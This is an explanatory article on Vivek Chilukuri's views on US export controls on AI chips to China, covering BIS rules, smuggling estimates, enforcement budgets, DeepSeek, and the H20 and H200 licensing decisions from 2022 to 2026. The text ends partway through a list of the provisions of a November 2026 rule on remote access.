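# Vivek Chilukuri on AI chip export controls and their enforcement against China

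## AI chips, export controls and Chilukuri's position in October 2023

Export controls forbid companies to send listed goods or technology abroad, or require a government license to do so. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's access to AI chips, the processors that companies run in large numbers to train and operate AI models. The controls also cover chipmaking tools, the machines and parts that factories need to make advanced chips. The Biden and Trump administrations have both revised the rules since. Supporters and critics disagree about how much the controls hold China back, how much they harm American companies and allies, and whether the government enforces them well enough.

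Vivek Chilukuri has taken part in this debate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where Chilukuri runs the program on technology and national security. CNAS (2023) announced the appointment on October 18, 2023, the day after Chilukuri's two-paragraph statement on chip controls came out. Besides chips, the job covers quantum technology, biotechnology, digital infrastructure and competition with China in emerging markets, according to CNAS's *Vivek Chilukuri* page. Chilukuri had previously worked for Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado who sits on the Senate intelligence committee, as senior policy adviser for technology, legislative director, deputy chief of staff and chief speechwriter. Earlier posts included advising the State Department's under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights.

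### Compute and the companies that supply it

Compute means the computing power available for training and running AI models. Developers train a model by passing vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal values. This process can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users requires additional chips. Researchers have found that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers put more compute into training, a pattern they call the scaling laws.

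Officials in the Biden administration expected that pattern to hold. McGuire, who served in the administration, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that in 2021 and 2022 they believed AI was improving exponentially. They thought systems that seemed only passable might soon be extremely good, and that chips would matter more as AI improved.

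Governments can also control compute more easily than ideas. Chips are physical goods with a narrow supply chain, while algorithms and know-how spread readily, as a colleague of Chilukuri's pointed out in CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and American and Japanese firms supply many of the other tools. When the first controls arrived, US companies had designed more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International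 Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

Compute has stayed scarce. Rental prices for a chip normally fall as better ones arrive, but CNAS (2026) found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years before. This is good evidence of demand, but it does not prove that the country with the most chips will have the best AI. Export controls are also not the only reason Chinese companies have fewer chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites a gap in investment. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

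### How a license requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls and decides on license applications. BIS describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. To determine whether a sale needs a license, an exporter compares the product with those descriptions and checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If a license is required, the exporter applies, and BIS can approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

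When BIS reviews a license application under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under a "presumption of approval", it approves unless there is a strong reason to refuse. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters must check for before they ship. American rules can also cover chips made abroad, for example in Taiwan, if they contain American components or if the manufacturer used American tools or software.

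BIS announced the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Greg Allen of CSIS identified three goals behind them, which CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* summarizes:

- cut off China's supply of high-end chips for AI and supercomputing;
- stop China from designing and making its own, by blocking advanced design software and chipmaking tools;
- stop China from building its own tools, by blocking Western components.

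The rules covered particular items, uses and buyers, as well as the help that US persons and companies could provide. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, a critical account, notes that Chinese semiconductor output fell 17 percent year on year in the first two months of 2023. Chip sales were falling worldwide at the time, so the controls explain at most part of the decline.

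The 2022 threshold depended largely on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, because developers split the training of a large model across many processors. Nvidia soon reduced the data exchange rate of its A100 and H100 chips to just below the limit and sold the new versions to China. Chinese technology companies ordered $5 billion worth of uncontrolled American AI chips, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023).

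BIS answered on October 17, 2023. In staff comments that CNAS (2023) published that day, Tim Fist, a fellow in Chilukuri's program, and Thomas Krueger, an adjunct senior fellow, explained much of the detail. The main changes were these:

- BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold and adopted one for "performance density", which is a chip's performance on calculations relevant to machine learning divided by its silicon area. Buyers could otherwise combine a larger number of weaker chips into an equally powerful system.
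- Exporters now needed licenses for dozens more countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. BIS would presume approval for countries that were not under a US arms embargo.
- Overseas subsidiaries and branches of Chinese firms came under the license requirement too.
- Some consumer graphics chips fell within the rules, with an exception for exporters who notified BIS.
- BIS claimed authority over certain foreign-made chipmaking tools that allied governments did not control themselves.

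According to Krueger, Commerce justified the controls by citing China's military modernization and human rights violations. It also warned of a Chinese plan to field by 2027 a military that could deter the United States from intervening in a conflict over Taiwan.

Fist immediately spotted a weakness in the new chip threshold. The area in the formula includes all the logic on the chip, even logic that does no machine learning work. In an invented example, a chip that scores 3,000 on 500 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 6. Adding 250 square millimeters of other logic lowers the density to 4 and leaves the chip exactly as useful as before. The extra silicon costs money, which limits this workaround but doesn't rule it out.

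### What a compute advantage is worth in time

The case for controls rests on the compute advantage, which is the lead the United States and its allies have over China in the quantity and quality of compute. The following example uses round numbers to show how to convert that lead into years. It does not estimate China's actual position.

Suppose the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, and a rival has a tenth as much as the leader. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown tenfold. At fourfold a year, that takes log 10 divided by log 4, or about 1.7 years. If both sides keep growing at the same rate, the rival stays 1.7 years behind for good. Other assumptions give other answers:

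| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Yearly growth on both sides | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 times | 0.8 years |
| One tenth | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| One hundredth | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| One tenth | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| One tenth | 4 times, plus better methods open to both | 0.9 years |

The last row matters most. According to CNAS's 2025 paper on global compute, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a model of equal capability every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in hardware, this increases effective compute more than elevenfold a year and shrinks the same tenfold handicap to about 11 months.

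So 1.7 years is too high if the rival has access to the leader's methods, can train on the outputs of the leader's models, pools its chips in one or two projects, or has uncounted chips that it smuggled or rented. CNAS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance.

The figure is too low if the rival's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. If the rival's compute did not grow at all, it would fall from a tenth of the leader's to a fortieth within a year. The figure is also too low if the leader uses spare chips for experiments that produce better methods and keeps the results secret, because its lead then compounds. The calculation also leaves out that a country with an equally good model may still lack the chips to run it for many users.

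### The statement of October 17, 2023

Chilukuri opened by writing that, even with the rules, America "cannot stop China from developing or accessing advanced chips". Chilukuri compared China to North Korea, which built a nuclear weapon despite its poverty and isolation, and argued that a Chinese government that regards such chips as essential to its economy and security will get them somehow.

This was a less ambitious goal than others had described for the policy. Six days earlier, an article in Foreign Affairs (2023) had described the Biden administration as hoping to cut off China's access altogether. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, described the goal similarly in comments published alongside Chilukuri's.

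The comparison with North Korea works as a warning about determined governments, and China has far more money and engineers than North Korea ever had. It is a weaker guide to how useful controls are. A handful of nuclear weapons gives a country most of the deterrence it wants, even if they are crude and arrive decades late. Quantity and timing matter more with AI chips, so a country that makes a few thousand chips of a type its rival has already replaced is still behind. A policy of delay is therefore easier to defend than the comparison might suggest.

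For Chilukuri, the question for the government was how long it could slow China's development "and ideally, maintain a permanent lead". A permanent lead is much harder to achieve, because it requires American and allied compute to grow at least as fast as China's, year after year.

Chilukuri also described what the controls would require of the government. It would have to close new loopholes, which are legal ways for Chinese firms to get controlled chips, or the use of them, despite the purpose of the rules. It would also have to keep up with changes in chip design and manufacture, and avoid escalating the competition so far that the costs to US consumers, businesses and allies outweighed the benefits. Chilukuri did not say how to measure those costs or benefits. This omission matters because lost sales show up in company accounts within months, while the benefit is harder to measure because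 it consists of China not yet having something it would otherwise have had.

In the second paragraph of the statement, Chilukuri argued that slowing China is "necessary but insufficient" and that the United States must give "equal if not greater attention" to its own chip and AI industries. Chilukuri wanted faster domestic production of cutting-edge chips, immigration reform to attract data scientists and electrical engineers, a balance between regulation, innovation and consumer protection, and possible support for chip research and design. Chilukuri said the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, had largely omitted research and design. This criticism is more accurate for design than for research, for which the law set aside about $11 billion.

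In the same collection, Emily Kilcrease, who directs the CNAS program on energy, economics and security, emphasized the role of allies. She said the 2022 controls had looked risky partly because Washington was acting alone, but that its main partners were better aligned with it a year later. Chilukuri mentioned allies only among those who might bear costs. Kilcrease also described access to cloud computing as an unresolved problem, because it could let Chinese companies use controlled chips without importing them, while Chilukuri mentioned loopholes only in general terms.

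Fist focused on the text of the rules and judged them a step in the right direction, with a reservation about silicon area. Chilukuri wanted to limit the downsides of controls. Sam Howell, a research associate in his program, went further, warning that controls could be counterproductive if they impeded innovation, handicapped US companies or reduced access to foreign talent.

### Whether a delay justifies the controls

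Few critics now dispute that controls slow China down to some extent. Wessner (2026) accepts in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they can delay China's progress, but denies that they can secure lasting American leadership. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) holds that controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Chilukuri had conceded this in 2023. The debate is about how much the delay is worth and whether the controls also shorten it.

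The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) treats time as the main benefit of the controls, which slow China while Washington rebuilds its own industry and assembles a coalition. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly describes controls as half of a strategy, with industrial policy and foreign partnerships as the other half. On this reasoning, the case for controls depends on Chilukuri's domestic agenda, and a government that pursued the controls but neglected the agenda would accept their drawbacks for only a temporary gain.

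The value of the delay also depends on what kind of race this is. If whoever first builds some very powerful system gains a decisive advantage, a year could matter enormously. Brookings describes China as pursuing a different approach to AI, in which compute is not the only deciding factor. In that case, a year's lead at the frontier matters less.

The most serious objection is that the controls lead China to replace American chips and tools with its own. Shivakumar, Wessner and Thomas Howell make this case in the CSIS paper on the limits of chip controls, calling the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They argue that Beijing had put most of its money into manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and that the controls pushed it into an all-out effort to develop its own. Meanwhile, they say, American and allied firms lost revenue that pays for research.

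In August 2023, before Chilukuri wrote, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, even though US controls had effectively shut the company out of 5G smartphones. According to CSIS, Huawei's own design subsidiary designed the phone's main chip and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, made it. The phone showed that SMIC could make a fairly advanced chip under sanctions. It was much weaker evidence of how many SMIC could make, at what cost, or how soon it could produce the much larger chips that AI requires.

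It is also hard to say how much of China's effort the controls caused, and only that part counts against them. Beijing had set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules.

The same arithmetic shows how much extra effort China would need to offset the controls. Suppose that China would hold steady at a third of American compute without controls, and that controls cut this to a tenth. Suppose too that the controls spur enough domestic production for Chinese compute to grow fivefold a year, against America's fourfold. China would then need more than five years to get back to a third, and about ten to draw level. If its compute grew sixfold a year, it would be back at a third in three years and level in under six. Once China passed a third, the United States would be worse off than if it had imposed no controls. These numbers are again invented, but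 they show that for the controls to work, either Chinese production must not grow much faster than American supply, or the United States must gain something lasting before China catches up.

Banning chip sales to China gives Chinese manufacturers a captive market, while banning sales of chipmaking tools makes it harder for them to serve that market. Despite its doubts, the CSIS paper accepts that controls on tools can work, because the machines are heavy, sold in small lots and difficult to install and maintain. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends keeping China dependent on imports of advanced chips, which suggests blocking the tools while still selling at least some chips. Chilukuri's statement mentions chip fabrication but does not distinguish between the two kinds of control, and the argument that controls delay China is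 stronger for tools.

On the most favorable reading, the controls on chipmaking tools have worked. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which calls for banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, describes Chinese production of AI chips as severely constrained and at least one generation behind. Nobody could have known this in October 2023. *All In*, an analysis of the new rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, called them a bet that time and innovation were on America's side even as China sped up substitution. "Slow, not stop" was a reasonable basis for that bet, provided that someone kept checking whether it was working.

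In December 2024, Chilukuri published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* with Fist and Tao Burga, a CNAS working paper that is more critical of the existing rules than the 2023 statement. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a given dangerous capability needs less hardware over time. By the eight-month figure, better algorithms alone would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute in a little over two years. Controls meant to deny China a specific capability must therefore cover more products every year, at growing cost to exporters, and give foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers. A policy that only tries to preserve a lead partly avoids this problem, because the leader also benefits from better algorithms.

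The three authors also found that the rules were hard to enforce. Neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip after it left the country, so BIS relied on exporters to check buyers against the Entity List. A smuggler can set up a new shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to get it onto the list.

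## Smuggling, DeepSeek and the case for stronger enforcement, 2024 to 2025

### How smugglers get chips to China

The Information, a technology news site, traced one large smuggling operation by interviewing smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, break it down into steps:

1. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, for $120 million. It placed the order with a broker in Malaysia.
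2. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company, with its own website and email address, to hide that the buyer was Chinese.
3. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips when they arrived, in case Nvidia sent someone to inspect them.
4. Some weeks later, the chips went on to China.

Other smugglers label their shipments as tea or toys. The Financial Times reported that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen.

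These methods work because Nvidia often does not deal with the final user. It typically sells chips to companies such as Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through several distributors. The law gives each seller little reason to look beyond its own customer. An exporter commits a crime only if it willfully breaks the rules. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations urged BIS to charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to look into red flags.

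Press reports suggest that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States, and that delivery in 2024 took weeks rather than months. Smugglers charge more when supplies are short or arrest is likely, so the small markup is a sign that enforcement was not hindering them.

### How many chips

Grunewald is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Fist had criticized the silicon-area formula in 2023 and was now an adjunct senior fellow in Chilukuri's program. CNAS published their working paper in June 2025. They thank Chilukuri for feedback on it, but the estimates and recommendations are their own.

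Their central estimate is that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of the new estimate.

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so the two built a Monte Carlo simulation of the trade, running it many times with different values for each unknown. The model has two smuggling routes. In one, many small vendors use shell companies to buy chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China.

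The estimate for small vendors starts from a Wall Street Journal count of about 70 sellers advertising banned Nvidia chips, 25 of which the reporters had verified. The model assumes that the true number was probably between 38 and 150. Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. The average in news reports was about 200 chips a year, which would make 14,000 chips for 70 vendors. But reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more, so the model uses a range for average sales from 17 chips a month, which matches the 200 a year, up to 1,000. At 1,000 a month, the same 70 vendors would sell 840,000 chips a year. The central estimate depends heavily on average sales per vendor, for which there is no good measurement.

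The documented cases support the bottom of the range better than the middle. Besides the Malaysian order, journalists reported another worth $103 million, and authorities in Singapore arrested three people in January 2025 over servers worth $390 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order, these three cases come to about 12,000 chips, assuming all of them reached China. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They accept that some listings were probably fake, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that the trade exists. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) describes how senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive for numbers in December 2026, when the question was still open.

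Smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, according to the central estimate, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. With compute growing fourfold a year, having 10 percent less sets a country back by about four weeks, and having 40 percent less sets it back by a little over four months. The effect on the race could be larger if the best Chinese developers bought most of the smuggled chips.

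TSMC's production for Huawei was a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling. By the estimates Grunewald and Fist use, TSMC made enough processors for Huawei to assemble 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend AI chips. Even if each was only a third as powerful as the best banned chip, together they would match the computing power of at least 250,000 banned chips. Better policing of resellers in Malaysia would not have affected this production. TSMC was under investigation over it in 2025.

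### What Grunewald and Fist recommend

The working paper has six recommendations:

- Chip companies and their distributors should check buyers more thoroughly, demand the same from the firms they supply, and report to BIS on what they do.
- BIS should require a notice within a month whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad.
- Chip designers should add location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is still where its license says it should be.
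- Intelligence agencies should investigate smuggling networks and share the results with BIS.
- Congress should reward whistleblowers, and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty.
- Congress should grant the White House's request to raise BIS's budget to $313 million for fiscal year 2026.

Location verification would work by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers, since the signal travels both ways, and this rules out mainland China. A slow response is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays. In the Malaysian case, regular checks would have revealed the chips' removal from the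 data center only after it had happened.

Rewards for informants are well suited to catching chip smugglers, because brokers and sales staff know things that an inspector in a data center cannot see. The model for these rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty.

### BIS's staff and budget

Before the November 2024 election, Greg Allen of CSIS put BIS's staff at fewer than 600 and its budget at just under $200 million. Chips are one of hundreds of technologies the agency covers. Allen wanted it to have more money, more skilled staff, better data analysis tools, and the kind of help that intelligence agencies gave to export enforcement during the Cold War.

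Only part of the agency does enforcement. In a speech that BIS published during the Biden administration, its head of export enforcement said it had about 150 agents and 40 analysts. In 2021, there were more than 32 million exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Resource | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget, mid-2025 | $191 million | Grunewald and Fist |
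| Enforcement budget, 2024 | $55 million | Grunewald and Fist |
| Enforcement agents and analysts | About 190 | BIS |
| Export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia | 6 | Grunewald and Fist |
| In-house Mandarin speakers, May 2024 | Reportedly 2 | Grunewald and Fist |

This works out at about 168,000 exports a year for each agent or analyst. Most exports are harmless, so the ratio overstates the difficulty of the job. AI chips should be easier to track than most goods, because Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market and sells through a limited number of server makers. At the usual eight chips to a server, the central smuggling estimate comes to 17,500 servers. Enforcement abroad is harder. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and Chinese law and a US-Chinese agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

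The $313 million request would be a 64 percent increase. Grunewald and Fist argue that the increase could pay for itself if BIS collected penalties on just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2 percent of their central estimate. In February 2026, BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, would pay $252 million for illegal exports, more than the agency's 2025 budget. But Applied Materials is a large American company that can pay and wants to keep exporting, while a shell company in Malaysia can disappear. The increase would probably pay for itself only if BIS could hold chip and server companies responsible for sales further down the chain, which again raises the problem of proving what those companies knew.

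In September 2025, Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer and CNAS fellow, proposed a cheaper first step on the national security law website Lawfare, in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025). About ten specialists from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency would work inside BIS, tracing smuggling routes and shell companies every day rather than only when investigators open a case. The agencies could arrange this among themselves without new laws or money, although Chung thought BIS would eventually need more resources and secure offices.

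With better intelligence, BIS could add suspicious firms to its lists before they buy anything. But companies might tell BIS less if they feared that spy agencies would see their commercial secrets, so Chung proposes keeping company reports away from the intelligence staff. A more basic problem is that the Commerce Department must both promote and restrict exports. Chung blames this conflict for stalling stricter measures and admits it is unclear whether better intelligence would resolve it.

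Chilukuri's contribution on enforcement in 2024 and 2025 was the December 2024 paper with Fist and Burga. Allen, Grunewald, Fist and Chung called for a larger BIS budget in those years, but Chilukuri does not appear to have done so directly.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

In July 2025, the news outlet Mint asked Chilukuri why the United States was leading in AI despite DeepSeek. The answer, in CNAS's *The Country Which Throws More Money Into Big Data Centres* (2025), was that the country that puts more "money and chips into big data centres" can train more models and earn more from them, and that the United States can do this much more than China. DeepSeek had become the main evidence against this compute-advantage argument.

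DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for just $5.6 million. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that technology stocks fell sharply. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing resources. He added that overly broad controls would cost American companies sales around the world and do little for US leadership in AI. A year and a half later, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, was still raising the objection about Chinese self-sufficiency. In *The China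 Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), he accepts that the controls caused friction for China but adds that they strengthened competing AI ecosystems.

Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, the vast majority were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold legally in China. Nvidia made the H800, a slowed version of the H100, after the 2022 rules and sold it for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it. Grunewald and Fist put its computing performance only 10 to 30 percent below that of chips sold elsewhere. DeepSeek's parent company had also acquired 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

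Researchers at the University of Virginia found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025). They calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have produced the reported efficiency on the 2,048 H800s it claimed to have used, but they could not confirm that it had used those chips. It is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it. A company that trained on smuggled chips could therefore report a plausible set of legal ones, and nobody could disprove the claim from the model alone.

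The $5.6 million is also a poor measure of what it takes to compete. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting 2,048 chips costs about $98,000 a day, so the money would cover about eight weeks of training. It would not cover buying the chips or running the experiments through which the company learned how to train the model.

DeepSeek's founder supported the defenders' case in 2024, saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this before the company released its best-known models, so the remark shows that the controls hurt but not how much. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in a Carnegie Endowment interview (2025) that a company with efficient methods still gains from more chips, because it can run more experiments and generate more data.

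The episode is strong evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn and that BIS took too long to fix it, but weak evidence about the October 2023 rules, because DeepSeek could still use chips it had bought earlier. It also does not show that the controls caused the new methods, since every developer has a reason to save compute and DeepSeek might have found the same savings with more chips. Villasenor's argument is stronger as a warning about the future, because efficient methods will remain useful even if the chip shortage ends. DeepSeek was still using Nvidia's chips, so its models provide no evidence about Chinese companies replacing Nvidia. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips, according to data that Grunewald and Fist cite.

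### The H20 and chip sales to the Gulf

After BIS banned the H800, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits and reportedly shipped one million of them in 2024. Grunewald and Fist say the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best legal one. On that ratio, a million H20s could do about as much training as 143,000 of the best banned chips, so legal sales of this one product gave China roughly as much training capacity as the central estimate for smuggling.

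The Trump administration restricted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). In August, the government licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favors stricter controls, called the July decision a mistake. FDD (2025) argued that Chinese military units preferred American chips because Chinese ones performed worse, and that the sales would help China's AI industry when it was short of computing power.

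Beijing then moved to restrict its own companies' purchases after Lutnick said on television that the United States did not sell China even its third-best chips, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek released a new model that August and said the model's format suited the next generation of Chinese chips. Nvidia halted H20 production for China, according to CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production*.

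Lutnick's plan could work only if Beijing let Chinese developers become dependent on American chips. Beijing's response also weakens the claim that American controls drive China to make its own chips, because it turned away from Nvidia just as Washington was loosening the controls. But by then Beijing had seen nearly three years of controls, including a ban reversed within a few months, and had good reason to distrust American supply. The H20 episode doesn't show how much Beijing was reacting to the controls and how much it was acting on a long-standing wish for self-reliance.

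The administration was also promoting chip sales to the Gulf. In May 2025, the Saudi company Humain announced data centers that would hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips within five years, beginning with 18,000 (Fortune, 2025). Members of Congress from both parties called for safeguards to keep the technology from leaking to China, according to The Cipher Brief. The completed project could hold more chips than the central estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024, so even a small leak would matter. Large, known data centers are easier to inspect than a chain of resellers, and Chung wanted them monitored continuously.

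Chilukuri does not appear to have taken a detailed position on the H20 or the Gulf sales in 2025. *Sharper* (2025), CNAS's August collection of its experts' work on the H20, featured Liza Tobin, Geoffrey Gertz, Janet Egan and others. The press items that CNAS lists for Chilukuri include a story about Saudi Arabia's ambition to become an AI exporter.

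## Licensed sales, overseas data centers and the appeal to Congress in 2026

### The January rule on the H200

In January 2026, BIS opened the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, the best chip of its previous generation. Applications to export it had faced a presumption of denial. BIS now decides them case by case, if they meet several conditions:

- The chip must stay below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The H200 does, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.
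- The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and will not lose manufacturing capacity to the Chinese order.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep out military users.
- The total processing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers.

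The government also collects an import tariff of 25 percent of the chips' value when they enter the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* identified two possible legal obstacles to the earlier revenue-sharing deal on the H20: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for licenses. An import tariff avoids the wording of both prohibitions, though it costs the seller about as much as the revenue-sharing deal would.

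One estimate puts the cap at about 890,000 H200s, which implies American sales of nearly 1.8 million. Because the cap is a proportion of those sales, it rises whenever Nvidia sells more H200s in the United States.

BIS measures a chip's processing power by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 comes out far ahead of the H20, the weakened chip that Washington banned and then allowed again in 2025:

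| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 989 |
| Multiplied by 16 bits | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Relative to the H20 | 1 | 6.7 |

At that ratio, 890,000 H200s have the processing power of about 6 million H20s, six times the number Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in 2024. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing similarly called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China. The ratio is a fair guide for training, but memory speed often matters more for running finished models, and the H200's memory is only about 1.2 times as fast as the H20's.

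The cap is also large compared with China's own production. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, David Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. An H200 has about 40% of the processing power of a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the full cap of 890,000 H200s would equal about 356,000 B300s, more than twice the high estimate for Huawei.

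Few H200s appear to have reached China in the first months. In January, Chinese customs officials told their agents not to let the chip in. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Nvidia had licenses for limited quantities by May but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments soon because both governments were restricting them. In late November, Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents showed the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Neither those approvals nor the 890,000 figure, which measures what the rule permits, shows how many chips China received.

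### Four tests of enforcement

In March, the Justice Department charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with smuggling. Prosecutors said that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and specifically alleged that about $510 million worth went to China. The Senate Banking Committee later used the smaller figure. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order of 2024, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 50,000. Even the smaller number nearly doubles the total from the three earlier cases that journalists and the Singapore authorities had documented.

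The accused were insiders at the seller, so better screening of buyers would not fix the weakness this case exposed. Prosecutors also alleged that the accused set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. A check on the location of the chips themselves would be harder to fool this way, provided the smugglers could not tamper with it.

Within days, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urging him to pause or reconsider all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They also asked whether remarks about smuggling by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had misled the officials who licensed sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).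 Smuggling bears on licensing because a government that believes there is little of it has less reason to worry about where licensed chips end up.

On May 31, BIS issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, which its October 2023 rules already covered. The need for further guidance suggests that exporters had misunderstood the requirement or had not been following it. The guidance did not restrict rented computing power, so a Chinese subsidiary that could not buy chips could still pay to use them at an independent data center nearby.

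Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had reportedly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, became the best-known example of this problem. Such a company might rent its chips to Chinese customers over the internet, which was generally legal before November 2026, or ship them to China, which was not. Sales records don't show which it is doing, and an inspector who finds the chips in place one day learns little about whether they will stay there. Nash reported that by late November, federal investigators were examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips to China, and that Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms.

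On November 16, BIS filed a rule to restrict rented access, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep Chinese firms from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It also credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual because BIS normally writes export controls itself. At the time, lawmakers were asking how Commerce had handled the controls.

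The main provisions are these, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary:

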